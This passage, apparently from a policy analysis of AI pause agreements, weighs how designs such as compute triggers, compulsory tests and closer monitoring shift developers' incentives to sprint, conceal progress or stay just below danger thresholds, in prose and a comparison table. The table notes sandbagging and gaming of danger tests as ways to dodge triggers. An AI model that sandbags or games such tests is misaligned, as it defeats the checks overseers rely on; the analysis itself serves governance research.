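Stricter consequences for disclosed progress raise the reward for hiding it. In the example above, doubling the length of the pause, which would bring its cost to $6 billion, would raise the chance of discovery needed to deter concealment from 37.5 to about 55 percent. If drafters lengthen a pause without improving the inspections, fewer pauses may start.

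Better inspections may also lead a company that would have crossed the line in secret to stop just below it, because hiding has become riskier. That is an improvement, but only a partial one if the line leaves too little breakout time.

The table compares each design with a joint pause that takes effect six months after a model fails a danger test and lets developers keep whatever they have finished by then. "Stronger" means the design increases the incentive in that column. The entries are judgements about the direction of each effect, since hardly any of these designs has a track record in AI.

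| Design | Sprint | Concealment | Threshold avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdated baseline | Weaker | Stronger: companies may hide copies of models they must give up | Little change |
| One ceiling for all developers | Weaker | Stronger: permitted training can hide a larger project | Stronger: everyone can catch up to the ceiling and wait there |
| Pause only for the developer that crosses | Weaker: no frozen ranking | Stronger: reporting costs the company its position | Stronger |
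| Compute trigger | Little change | Weaker for large runs | Stronger: better methods don't count |
| Pretraining-loss trigger | Slightly weaker | Little change | Stronger: worsening the number costs little |
| Limit on assessed risk | Weaker: haste counts as danger | Stronger: the company supplies the evidence | Weaker for capability, but companies press assessors for lower estimates |
| Two alarms from different measures | Little change | Little change | Weaker: a developer must game both |
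| Low limit based on breakout time | Little change | Stronger: a reported discovery can lower the limit | Just as common, but less dangerous |
| Closer monitoring | Little change | Weaker, though honest companies may resist to protect secrets | Stronger: stopping short replaces hiding |
| Compulsory tests | Little change | Weaker: nobody can skip a test | Stronger: sandbagging replaces skipping |
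| Shorter notice | Smaller, but often still profitable | Weaker: rivals have less time to react to a warning | Little change |
| Obligations that grow with capability | Weaker | Stronger if reported gains tighten the rules | Weaker |
| Longer intervals between releases | Weaker | Stronger: models stay internal for longer | Stronger: large upgrades become "minor" ones |
| Wait before research use | Weaker | Weaker towards the public, stronger towards auditors | Stronger if only significant upgrades count |
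| Undisclosed line | Stronger if the pause is joint | Stronger: any reported result might start a pause | Weaker |
| Protection for early disclosure | Stronger: a dangerous model costs less to build | Weaker | Weaker: crossing the line costs less |
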